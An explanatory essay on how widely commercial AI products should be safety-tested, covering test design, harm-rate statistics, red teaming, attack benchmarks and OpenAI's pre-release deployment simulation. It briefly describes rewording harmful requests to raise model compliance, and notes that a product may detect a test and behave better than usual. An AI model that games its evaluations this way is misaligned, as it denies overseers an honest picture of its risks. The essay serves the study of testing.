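# How widely commercial AI products should be safety-tested, and what makes a good test case

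## What it means to test an AI product for every use

Testing an AI product for safety means giving it chosen inputs, or placing it in chosen situations, and scoring what it does against a rule. The aim is to estimate how often the product would do harm once people are using it. "Safety" has a broad sense here. The British government defines it as the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate, according to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for the UK House of Commons Library. Such harms include a chatbot putting peanuts in a recipe for someone with a nut allergy, or helping a fraudster write convincing letters.

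Large AI companies already test their products, but people disagree about whether the tests should cover everything people do with a product or only selected uses. Those who want companies to "test it for every use" may have quite different tests in mind, because the phrase can mean at least four things.

### What a test consists of

The *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes testing as one of several methods of evaluation. Testing differs from the others because it follows a strict procedure to measure some characteristic of a system, using steps that another person could repeat.

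To test a chatbot that plans meals, a tester might write a message that asks for a hamburger recipe and mentions a nut allergy. Before sending it, the tester also writes a scoring rule: the chatbot fails if its recipe contains nuts or if it gives no recipe. The message and the rule together make one *test case*. After the chatbot responds, a *grader* (a person, a program or another AI model) applies the rule.

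*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the weaknesses of each type of grader. Programs are fast and cheap but brittle. For example, a program that checks for nuts by searching a recipe for the word "nut" would pass a recipe with almonds. AI graders handle free text better, but their verdicts can vary between runs and must be checked against human judgment. Human experts set the standard but are slow and expensive. Graders must also be given the right evidence. If an AI agent reports that it has booked a flight, the test should check whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

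Because an AI model can respond differently to the same input each time, testers run a case more than once. Anthropic calculates that a system with a 75% success rate will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). The share of responses that are harmful, measured across many cases and attempts, is the *harm rate*. If 6 of 200 responses to people who mention an allergy contain the allergen, the measured harm rate for that kind of interaction is 3%.

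Someone then has to decide whether 3% is acceptable, ideally by comparing it with a *pass mark*, a result set in advance that the product must reach before release. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, suggests that some failures should block release however well the product does otherwise. For other failures, evaluators can compare the product with its previous version, similar products or human performance.

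### The model, the product and the companies behind them

The *model* is the trained AI. The *product* is what the customer uses, and consists of the model plus instructions, filters, tools, data and an interface. Three kinds of organisation may be involved in supplying it, for example when an online shoe shop uses a customer-service chatbot. The company that trained the model is the *developer*. The software firm that built the chatbot around the model, and sells it under its own name, is the *provider*. The shop, which put the chatbot on its website and supplied its refund policy, is the *deployer*.

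Suppose the chatbot promises a customer a refund within 60 days when the shop allows 30. Singapore AISI uses a fabricated refund policy to show how a risk can differ between a model and a product, since the same weakness in a general-purpose model might show up as an invented historical fact. The developer can measure how often its model makes things up, but it cannot test for this error because it has never seen the shop's policy. NIST says more generally that developers know their models in depth but seldom know how resellers and customers will use them, while end users know the setting but lack the technical insight.

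One company can hold more than one of these roles. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and also sells ChatGPT. When someone uses it at home, there is no separate deployer to run a further check.

### Benchmarks, stress tests and field trials

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test cases with fixed scoring, which anyone can run on different models to compare them. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives an AI system reported bugs from popular Python projects and checks its fixes by running the projects' tests. Singapore AISI cautions that a good benchmark score does not establish that a product is fit for sale, since a model may still fail once a company has added its own data, filters and workflows. A *stress test* is designed to provoke failure, and this category includes *red teaming*, in which testers act as attackers. In a *field trial*, ordinary people use the product for realistic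 tasks and the testers record what happens.

NIST tried all three approaches in a pilot called ARIA, using a fixed list of prompts in place of a public benchmark. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes seven applications from five organisations and three scenarios, including a meal planner. The meal planner's fixed list held eight prompts, one of them about nut allergies. Red teamers were told to extract recipes with forbidden ingredients, or to make the application withhold food information it should have given. Field testers planned a meal around their own needs and said how likely they were to cook it. The full report, NIST (2025), reproduces the materials.

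On a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier, one meal planner scored 6.30 on the fixed prompts, 3.39 under red teaming and 2.80 in the field trial. A travel planner, by contrast, did best on the fixed prompts (0.72) and worst under red teaming (2.88). These are single applications tested with short prompt lists, so the pilot cannot settle which kind of test is harsher in general, but it does show that a product's score depends heavily on the kind of test. Grading was also harder than the scores suggest, since in 111 of 741 judgments the pilot's annotators could not tell whether an application had broken its rules.

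### One product, many uses

A kettle's maker can list the ways it might hurt someone, such as by scalding or electric shock, and test for each. A hiring tool that ranks job applications can go wrong in more ways, but its buyers still want it for one purpose. People use a general-purpose chatbot for many purposes, including homework, medical worries, companionship and code.

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and the leading uses are practical guidance, writing and finding information. In figures from mid-2025, about one message in ten involved tutoring (United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*), 4.2% involved programming (Gizmodo), and 1.9% involved relationships and personal reflection (ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*). With 2.5 billion messages a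 day, even 1.9% comes to more than 47 million.

A product's *usage profile* is the set of things people do with it and how often they do each. Studies disagree about ChatGPT's usage profile. In the conversations that *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analysed, health was the most common use at 10.1%, followed by finance at 9.4%, roleplay at 6.4% and mental health at 5.7%. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In every country, the share of conversations in which users mainly express themselves, rather than ask for facts or delegate a task, rose over three years from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more.

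These numbers are not directly comparable because some are based on messages and others on conversations, the categories differ, and people paid to share their chat histories are not representative of the public. But both conversation studies found that use changed over time, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* found that participants moved towards more sensitive subjects. A usage profile made at launch may therefore be out of date a year or two later.

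NIST borrows from quality management the distinction between *verification*, which checks that a product meets its specification, and *validation*, which checks that it meets the requirements of a specific use. Testers must know the use before they can validate a product for it, so a provider whose customers keep finding new uses has no single set of requirements to validate against. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) therefore offers organisations a method for assembling their own assessment and prescribes no single test for all AI.

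### Four readings of "all uses"

*Coverage* is how much of a stated set the test cases reach. It depends on which set is chosen, and "all uses" can refer to four different sets.

Testing an AI product for every use can mean testing it for every kind of use. The tester sorts uses into categories such as tutoring, health questions and coding, and writes test cases for each. This is more practical than the literal reading, which could mean testing every message anyone might send. Nobody can do that, because NIST describes a "combinatorial explosion" of situations and only finite time and money to test them.

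A tester can also start from every kind of harm, listing what could go wrong, such as false information or leaks of personal data, and checking for each. Finally, testing for every use can mean testing under every condition, including the language of the conversation, the age of the user, the number of messages so far, and whether the product can use tools such as web search. The same request for diet advice is a different test when it comes from a thirteen-year-old, or at the end of a long exchange about body weight. Singapore AISI notes that some failures appear only over a sequence of steps, so a test with a single message will not reveal them.

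Suppose a provider writes 20 test cases for each of the 24 topic categories that OpenAI uses to classify ChatGPT conversations, for a total of 480. Each case is a single English message from an adult, with no tools available, and the answer is graded only for accuracy. A broader test could cover five of the risks that Singapore AISI lists (inaccurate content, undesirable content, biased recommendations, data leakage and unauthorised actions) under a modest range of conditions. Ten languages, three age groups, three conversation lengths, and tools on or off make 180 combinations.

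| Reading of "all uses" | Size of the set | What the 480 cases reach |
|---|---|---|
| Every kind of use | 24 categories | All 24 |
| Every kind of harm | 5 risks | 1 |
| Every condition | 180 combinations | 1, or about 0.6% |
| Every possible input | Practically unlimited | Next to nothing |

The provider could truthfully announce that it had tested the chatbot in every category of use, while knowing almost nothing about how the chatbot responds to a fourteen-year-old in Brazil who writes in Portuguese, forty messages into a conversation about feeling worthless. Such gaps are probably not rare. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella conclude that evaluation that puts English first and separates emotional support from ordinary tasks will miss the typical conversation in the countries they studied.

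A coverage figure, even full marks like those in the first row, means little until one has seen the list of categories behind it and how finely that list is divided. OpenAI also sorts its 24 topics into broader groups, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that one of these, "practical guidance", does not separate a question about symptoms from one about religious practice. A provider that counted by group could test practical guidance using only questions about gym routines and still report that it had covered every group.

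### Two positions on checking AI before sale

One side of the dispute wants AI treated like other consumer goods, which a company should check before selling. The psychiatrist Allen Frances (2026) takes this view of chatbots, writing that they should have been stress-tested before their public release and that testing must now cover every new model before launch, as well as the models already in use. Monperrus and Stenqvist, the testing specialists whom Frances interviews, call it "unconscionable" to use the public as guinea pigs and correct dangers only after people are harmed.

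A New Jersey bill draws the same comparison with consumer goods but relies on liability instead. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that the bill would class chatbots as consumer products and make it easier for injured users to sue. A provider could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care. Ross Barnes, an AI consultant who supports the approach, told Giella that customers who get bad advice do not mind whether a person or a model gave it, but "care who is responsible". This kind of liability gives providers a reason to test their products but does not require them to do so before sale.

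The other side would regulate most AI at the point of use, so that the rules depend more on the setting, such as a clinic or a bank, than on the technology in general. The UK government holds this position. In a written answer of April 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan called AI a general-purpose technology and said that "the vast majority of AI systems" should be regulated "at the point of ..." (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Parallel Parliament also records the same answer from Narayan in February, and Westminster Brief reports that Narayan has told the Commons the government is ensuring "robust regulation at the point of use".

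Some experts on other technologies tend towards a similar view. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* reports on case studies of eight fields, from aviation to nanoscience. The experts on genome editing and nanoscience favoured rules tailored to particular applications, arguing that risks are easier to assess once the use is known.

The two positions overlap more than their slogans do. Narayan also reported in the April answer that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models from leading companies, and that its findings had led to changes before deployment. That testing depends on the companies' voluntary cooperation, and British politicians disagree about whether this is enough. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the absence of safety evidence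 before release among ten critical gaps in the UK's framework. The committee was concerned with frontier AI, the most capable models, which it distinguished from conventional tools because these models can serve many purposes.

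## What a limited number of tests can show

A chatbot accepts almost any text, so testers cannot try every possible input. A 20-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10,000 choices for each word, which makes 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible messages. A computer that ran a billion tests a second would need about 3 × 10⁶³ years to try them all. Most of these messages are gibberish, but if only one in 10⁴⁰ made sense, 10⁴⁰ would still remain. Longer messages, uploaded files and the earlier turns of a conversation add still more possible inputs.

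Testers therefore have to use a sample to draw conclusions about inputs they never tried. Software engineers traditionally pick a small set of inputs so that each stands for many others, while statisticians draw inputs at random and calculate how far the sample's results could differ from the results for all inputs. AI products need the statistical approach more than ordinary software does, because the same question can get a good answer one time and a harmful one the next.

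### Letting one test stand for many

Suppose a payroll program taxes income above a threshold at a higher rate. A tester can divide all possible salaries into two classes, below and above the threshold, and try one or two from each, because the program treats every salary in a class the same way. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes this method as resting on a *uniformity hypothesis*, in which the tester keeps dividing the inputs until any two in the same class are equally good at revealing a given error.

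With a payroll program, the tester can check the hypothesis by reading the code. A language model has no such readable rules, and it can respond very differently to two requests that mean the same thing to a person. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used one AI model to reword harmful requests and then estimated how often other models would comply with each version. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful reply less than once in a million attempts. For the worst of 25 rewordings, which asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread", the estimate was 19%. A tester who put both questions in one class and tried only the original would almost certainly have passed the model.

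Testers also limit how many combinations of conditions they test. Suppose conversations vary in language, length, topic, the user's age group and the tools available, and each of these five factors has four possible values. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 combinations. *Pairwise testing* requires only that every pair of values from different factors, such as Portuguese and a teenage user, appears together in at least one test. There are 10 pairs of factors, each with 16 combinations of values, so there are 160 pairs of values to cover. Each test covers 10 of them, so at least 16 tests are needed, and a standard mathematical arrangement called an orthogonal array covers all 160 in exactly 16.

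The saving depends on failures coming from one condition or a pair of conditions. Any three of the factors have 64 combinations of values, and 16 tests can include at most 16 of them. If a chatbot goes wrong only when a teenager writes in Portuguese late in a long conversation, the 16 tests have at best a one-in-four chance of including that combination.

Even when a test covers a combination that can cause failure, one pass is weak evidence of safety, because the system may fail only some of the time. A chatbot that gave harmful answers 10% of the time under every combination would pass all 16 tests nearly one time in five (0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19).

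Wiesbrock adds that such methods cannot yield a valid failure rate, because they ignore how often each condition occurs in use. His example is a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs in photographs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the true accuracy would be 90.7%.

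Testers could correct their results by measuring each class separately and weighting it by how common it is. However, each class would then need enough tests to estimate its own failure rate, and pairwise testing is designed to avoid running that many. The method can still find, with few tests, failures that occur reliably under some pair of conditions, such as a filter that does not work in Hindi.

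### What a run without failures rules out

Suppose a product does harm in a share *p* of interactions of some kind. A test drawn at random from those interactions passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a harm rate of 1%, 100 tests will all pass about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), so 100 passes are a poor basis for claiming a rate below 1%.

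Testers conventionally ask for enough tests that a product with a harm rate exactly at the limit would pass them all no more than 5% of the time. For a limit of 1%, they need the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so 299 clean tests are enough. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figure, and 2,995 for a harm rate of 0.1%.

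After *n* clean tests, a tester can rule out rates above roughly 3/*n*. This approximation works because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small, and e⁻³ is almost exactly 0.05, so the limit is roughly the rate at which *np* equals 3. It is called the *rule of three*, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand on interpreting trials in which no patient came to harm. For 520 clean tests, the exact limit is 0.57%, or about one harmful reply in 174.

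The 5% is the probability that a product with a harm rate right at the limit would pass by luck. It is easily mistaken for the probability that the product is unsafe. To say how likely the product is to be safe, a tester must also judge how likely that was before the tests.

If one response is harmful, the tester needs 473 tests instead of 299 to rule out a 1% rate. Rates measured from a handful of failures are also less precise than they look. If 6 of 200 responses are harmful, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%.

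This arithmetic shapes the dispute over how widely to test, because every use that needs its own guarantee needs its own sample. With about 3,000 tests, a provider can rule out a 0.1% harm rate across all uses of its product combined, or a 1% rate in each of ten separate uses. OpenAI sorts ChatGPT conversations into 24 topics. Ruling out a 1% rate in each topic would take 7,176 tests, and ruling out 0.1% in each would take 71,880. A provider that wrote only 20 tests per topic and passed them all could rule out only rates above about 14% in any one topic.

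Testing more topics also raises the chance that at least one will look safe by luck. If all 24 topics had a true harm rate of exactly 1% and the provider ran 299 tests in each, there would be a 70% chance of finding no harm in at least one topic.

Pooling tests across groups requires fewer of them, but the average can hide a group that fares much worse. Wiesbrock gives the example of a railway system that may miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. If light-skinned and dark-skinned people were equally common, a system that missed light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million would roughly meet that limit on average. The tester therefore has to set the limit for each group and collect enough tests for each.

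### From test suites to a billion messages

Kaur applied the same arithmetic to eight widely used evaluation suites of 250 to 2,100 items, including AdvBench (520 prompts) and StrongREJECT (313). Seven are large enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%, but none is large enough to rule out 0.1%. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would complete StrongREJECT without a harmful reply 73% of the time.

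The table sets Kaur's figures beside the number of harmful replies that each rate would produce in a billion messages.

| True harm rate | Clean tests needed to rule it out at the 5% level | Chance that 520 tests show no harm | Chance that 10,000 tests show no harm | Harmful replies in a billion messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% | Practically zero | 10,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59.4% | Under 0.01% | 1,000,000 |
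| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 94.9% | 36.8% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 10,000 |

In the last row, the product gives 10,000 harmful replies per billion messages. A company could run 10,000 tests, far more than any of the eight suites contains, and still see no harmful replies about nine times out of ten. At ChatGPT's reported 2.5 billion messages a day, this rate would produce 25,000 harmful replies daily. If it applied only to the 1.9% of messages about relationships and personal reflection, there would still be about 475 a day.

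Kaur does not conclude that the suites are worthless, and the top row of the table suggests they are not. The paper measures how strongly a clean run of 520 prompts favours one harm rate over another twice as high. Such a run favours 0.5% over 1% by nearly 14 to 1, but it favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1, which is very weak evidence. A modest test can therefore detect common harms but not rare ones.

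Showing that a new version is safer than the old one takes more tests than setting an upper limit on one version's harm rate. Kaur calculates that a company would need about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the current test suites, the chance ranges from 15% to 59%.

Kaur acknowledges that the audit assumes harm rates rather than measuring them, and that the suites test different things. XSTest uses 250 safe prompts to check whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The results show what a suite of a given size could reveal, but they do not rank the suites by quality.

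If the grader detects only half of the harmful replies, 299 tests with no detected failures rule out a true rate of 2%, not 1%.

### Why near-duplicates count for less

These figures assume independent tests, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. Ten requests for a phishing email that differ only in the name of the bank are close to one test repeated ten times, because a model that refuses the first will probably refuse the rest.

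Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of prompts in a family of similar prompts. *ρ* measures how closely the results within a family agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (always). Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent tests. If *ρ* is 1, a family of ten prompts counts as one test.

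Any positive resemblance between prompts in a family weakens the evidence, and even a weak one can have a large effect. For families of 25 prompts with *ρ* at only 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. A suite of 520 such prompts is then worth about 153 independent ones, and a run with no failures rules out failure rates above roughly 2% instead of 0.57%. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation and recommends modeling the dependence between prompts for formal reporting.

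Repeated attempts at the same prompt raise a similar problem. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a fixed reference answer. Treating each prompt as one test, Kaur puts the true rate between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so the share of responses that are harmful matters most to them, but readers cannot calculate it from the published figures.

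### Where the argument comes from

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots, in software that controls aircraft, trains and nuclear plants. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. A tester running one copy would expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for a failure, or about 114,000 years with ten copies running at once.

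Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation later applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars. Human driving results in roughly one death per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to travel about 300 million miles without a fatal crash before anyone could say that they are at least as safe.

One response was to fix each bug as it appeared and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

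Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that software reliability improves more slowly as testing continues, because engineers find and remove the frequent bugs early, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Another response was to build several versions of a program and use the output that most of them agreed on. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail in a given hour is about one in 10 billion. Butler and Finelli objected that programmers may make the same mistakes. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than independence would predict. If the first two versions really failed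 together once in 10 million hours, a tester could run them for 100 years and most likely never see a joint failure.

The same caution should apply to a chatbot with a safety filter. If the model goes wrong once in 1,000 messages and the filter misses one harmful reply in 1,000, the product will do harm once in a million messages only if the two errors are unrelated. An unusual language or a coded phrase could cause both errors.

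The limit varies with how fast testers can work compared with users. Butler and Finelli calculated that, at ten tests a second, a system that receives one input a month could meet their standard after 16 days of testing. Testers are at a disadvantage with a chatbot that receives billions of messages a day.

In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied ever setting a universal limit. They wrote that faster computers had made very large simulated tests feasible, but that doubts had then shifted to whether the simulation and the scoring could be trusted.

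AI developers are now in much the same position. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, replayed earlier ChatGPT conversations with a new model and compared the results with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Before one release, the researchers set a threshold of about 0.003% for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour, which is what the rule of three gives for 100,000 conversations. None of the suites Kaur audited could detect behaviour nearly that rare. But the researchers point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. The chance of missing it is again about 90%.

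### Whether skilled attackers need fewer tests

Stress testers do not pick prompts at random, and Kaur argues that they can therefore avoid the limits these numbers imply, under a condition that companies seldom check. How much a failed attack shows depends on how much more often the attack would succeed against an unsafe product than against an acceptable one.

Suppose a red team's campaign would break an unsafe product 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign doesn't break the product, the odds that the product is acceptable rise by a factor of nine (0.9 divided by 0.1). A tester using fixed prompts to tell a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts to learn as much. If the same team would break even an acceptable product 85% of the time, its failure to break one raises the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur chose these percentages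 as illustrations, and nobody has measured them for a real red team.

To rely on such a campaign, a company would have to estimate both success rates. It could estimate the first by having the same team test a model known to have the weakness. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish how well their testers did against them. The company would also have to count an expert's 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, as one campaign rather than 100 independent tests. If the product detects the test and behaves better than usual, the campaign provides less evidence than calculated.

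Red teaming works best for finding out whether a product can be made to do something at all. One reproducible set of weapon instructions shows that the product can provide them, whereas no number of clean tests can prove that it can't. Red teaming is much less useful for estimating how often ordinary users will come to harm. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, point out that automated red teaming shifts the sample towards prompts that make the model fail, so its results reveal where a model fails but not how probable the failure is. Red teamers can find failures so unusual that no customer would meet them, and they can miss common ones by searching in the wrong place.

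### Forecasting failures from near-failures

A model that passes a test once may still have a small chance of failing it on the next attempt. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered each request once with its most likely reply, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

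Recording only a pass or fail loses the information in these small chances. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used them to predict failures that had not yet occurred. The study estimated each test prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the prompt would produce a given behaviour, and then examined how the highest of these probabilities grew as the set of prompts became larger.

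Suppose, for example, that the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing instructions for a poison gas, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. With ten times as many prompts, the exponent, ignoring its minus sign, shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000. The riskiest prompt in 100,000 would then produce the instructions about 1.7% of the time, although the tester has never seen the model do so. The actual method transforms the ten highest results so that this pattern becomes a straight line, then fits a line to them.

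The forecasts were useful but rough. When the researchers used 900 prompts to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of their forecasts for the single riskiest prompt were that close, and about a third were too low. Most of the misuse experiments tested for a specific dangerous sentence or keyword, which is easier to measure than harmful advice in general.

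Researchers have since tried other ways to measure rare failures with few tests. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful replies more often, sample its replies, and then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. Fifty such replies in 500 samples would give an estimated harm rate of 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. These estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the tester needs access to the model's weights, so most outside testers can't use the method on leading commercial models.

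Eshra and colleagues' method works without access to a model's weights. It divides a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. A tester might find the worst tenth of responses, generate variations on the prompts that caused them, and repeat the process. Three such steps reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). The researchers obtained estimates for 12 models, including two leading commercial ones, with as few as 200 responses. But they measured only excessively long and repetitive output, and they generated their prompts with a mathematical procedure rather than from users' messages. They warn that their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use.

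*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes fine-tuning the model itself so that forecasts from a small set of tasks match its worst results on a much larger set. That could make tests more informative, though a model that fails predictably may still fail too often.

These methods weaken the limit because each test yields more than a pass or a fail, but they rely on added assumptions. The most important one for forecasting is that the pattern continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked this up to about a thousand times the size of their smallest samples. Forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to a billion messages means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Butler and Finelli's objection to extrapolation applies at that scale, since nobody can run the tests that would confirm the forecast.

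The forecasts also assume that future prompts will come from the same mix as the test prompts, but that mix changes as attackers replace methods that stop working and customers find new uses. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, but they accept that this would not be enough if a new feature caused failures that no earlier conversation could trigger.

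## Test cases from ordinary use and test cases built to provoke failure

A harm rate depends on the mix of inputs tested. The same chatbot might respond harmfully to 5% of the requests that testers write to make it fail and to 0.05% of the messages the public sends. Williams and colleagues write that AI companies mostly test new models with prompts chosen because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. To estimate how often customers will come to harm, a tester also needs cases that resemble ordinary use.

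### Weighting tests by what people do

A usage profile lets a tester combine separate results into one realistic figure. In Wiesbrock's example of the cat and dog classifier, the testers who measured 94% and 86% could both have reached the true 90.7% if they had weighted their results for each animal by how common that animal is.

The same calculation works for a chatbot. Suppose testers measure a harm rate of 0.1% for writing help, 1% for health questions and 4% for companionship. If these uses make up 80%, 15% and 5% of messages, the overall harm rate is 0.43%. A tester who ran the same number of cases for each use and averaged the results would report 1.7%. If companionship later grows to 20% of messages and writing help shrinks to 65%, the overall rate rises to about 1%, even though the model is the same.

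Real profiles are harder to build because conditions depend on one another. Wiesbrock, whose main example is automatic trains, asks testers to record how common each condition is and then describe how conditions are linked. For instance, a train is unlikely to meet skiers in a hot, dry region. Software then calculates how likely each combination is, and the tester draws cases in those proportions. For a chatbot, a tester might record that long conversations are more often about personal troubles than short ones are.

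Wiesbrock concedes that hardly anyone has the resources to divide the conditions into classes so narrow that the failure rate is the same throughout each one. But Wiesbrock also reports that even a rough statistical model gave significantly better results than picking combinations of conditions without considering how common they are.

The tester also has to choose whether to base the profile on messages or people. Counting messages gives someone who chats with a companion bot all evening hundreds of times the weight of someone who asks one question about a medicine, while counting people weights them equally. A provider could report a low harm rate per message even if a small group of heavy users received harmful replies every week.

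### How far attack benchmarks are from ordinary requests

Kaur compared prompts from two popular attack benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Whether similarity was measured by the prompts' words or by their meanings as a language model represents them, the benchmark prompts had similarity scores of 0.18 to 0.19 with one another and less than 0.06 with the real queries.

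Running both AdvBench and HarmBench would not solve the problem. By Kaur's other measures, the two benchmarks differed from each other about as much as they differed from the real queries, and Kaur concludes that they cover a narrow and partly overlapping range of attacks.

A perfect score on an attack benchmark therefore sets no upper limit on the harm rate in ordinary use, unless the tester has separate reason to think the two are linked. A chatbot might refuse all 520 AdvBench prompts and still give the wrong dose whenever a parent asks about a child's painkillers. A much longer benchmark could also miss this fault if it contained no such questions.

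The LMSYS queries represent ordinary use, so Kaur did not show that the benchmarks differ from real attackers' requests. An attack benchmark could differ greatly from ordinary queries and still resemble real attacks, as its designers intend. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of none and thinks building one should come before expanding the existing benchmarks.

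### Replaying real conversations before release

The OpenAI study that replayed ChatGPT conversations with new models took its test cases directly from ordinary use. Williams and colleagues call the method *deployment simulation* and describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
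2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Write a fixed set of grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, old or new, and count how often it occurs. That count is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

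Suppose a user has been discussing a rash with GPT-5.2 and asks in the fourth message whether to stop taking a medicine. The researchers delete GPT-5.2's answer and have GPT-5.4 write a new one, which the user never sees. A grader then checks only the new answer.

The earlier replies in the conversation still come from GPT-5.2, so the replay cannot show how GPT-5.4 would have changed the conversation's course. If GPT-5.4 had told the user to call a doctor in its first reply, the conversation might never have reached the fourth message. In early experiments, however, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

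The study's 1.3 million conversations date from August 2025 to March 2026. All four models were versions of GPT-5 that reason before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate, help with violence or encouragement of emotional dependence. Most of the other nine involved misleading the user, for example by inventing the results of a web search.

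The researchers compared their forecasts with two simpler methods. One was to use a set of "Challenging Prompts", real messages that had made earlier models misbehave, which already informed OpenAI's launch decisions. The other was to assume that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the previous one.

The study left out business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, companies that build on OpenAI's models through its programming interface, and the coding tool Codex. It also excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The results therefore cover much of consumer ChatGPT, but not a bank's chatbot that runs on the same model. Even the consumer figures may be too low, because people might well use temporary chats for their most sensitive subjects.

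### What the forecasts got right and wrong

In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the Challenging Prompts in 7. The gap is narrower when smaller changes are included, with the simulation correct in 20 of 27 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

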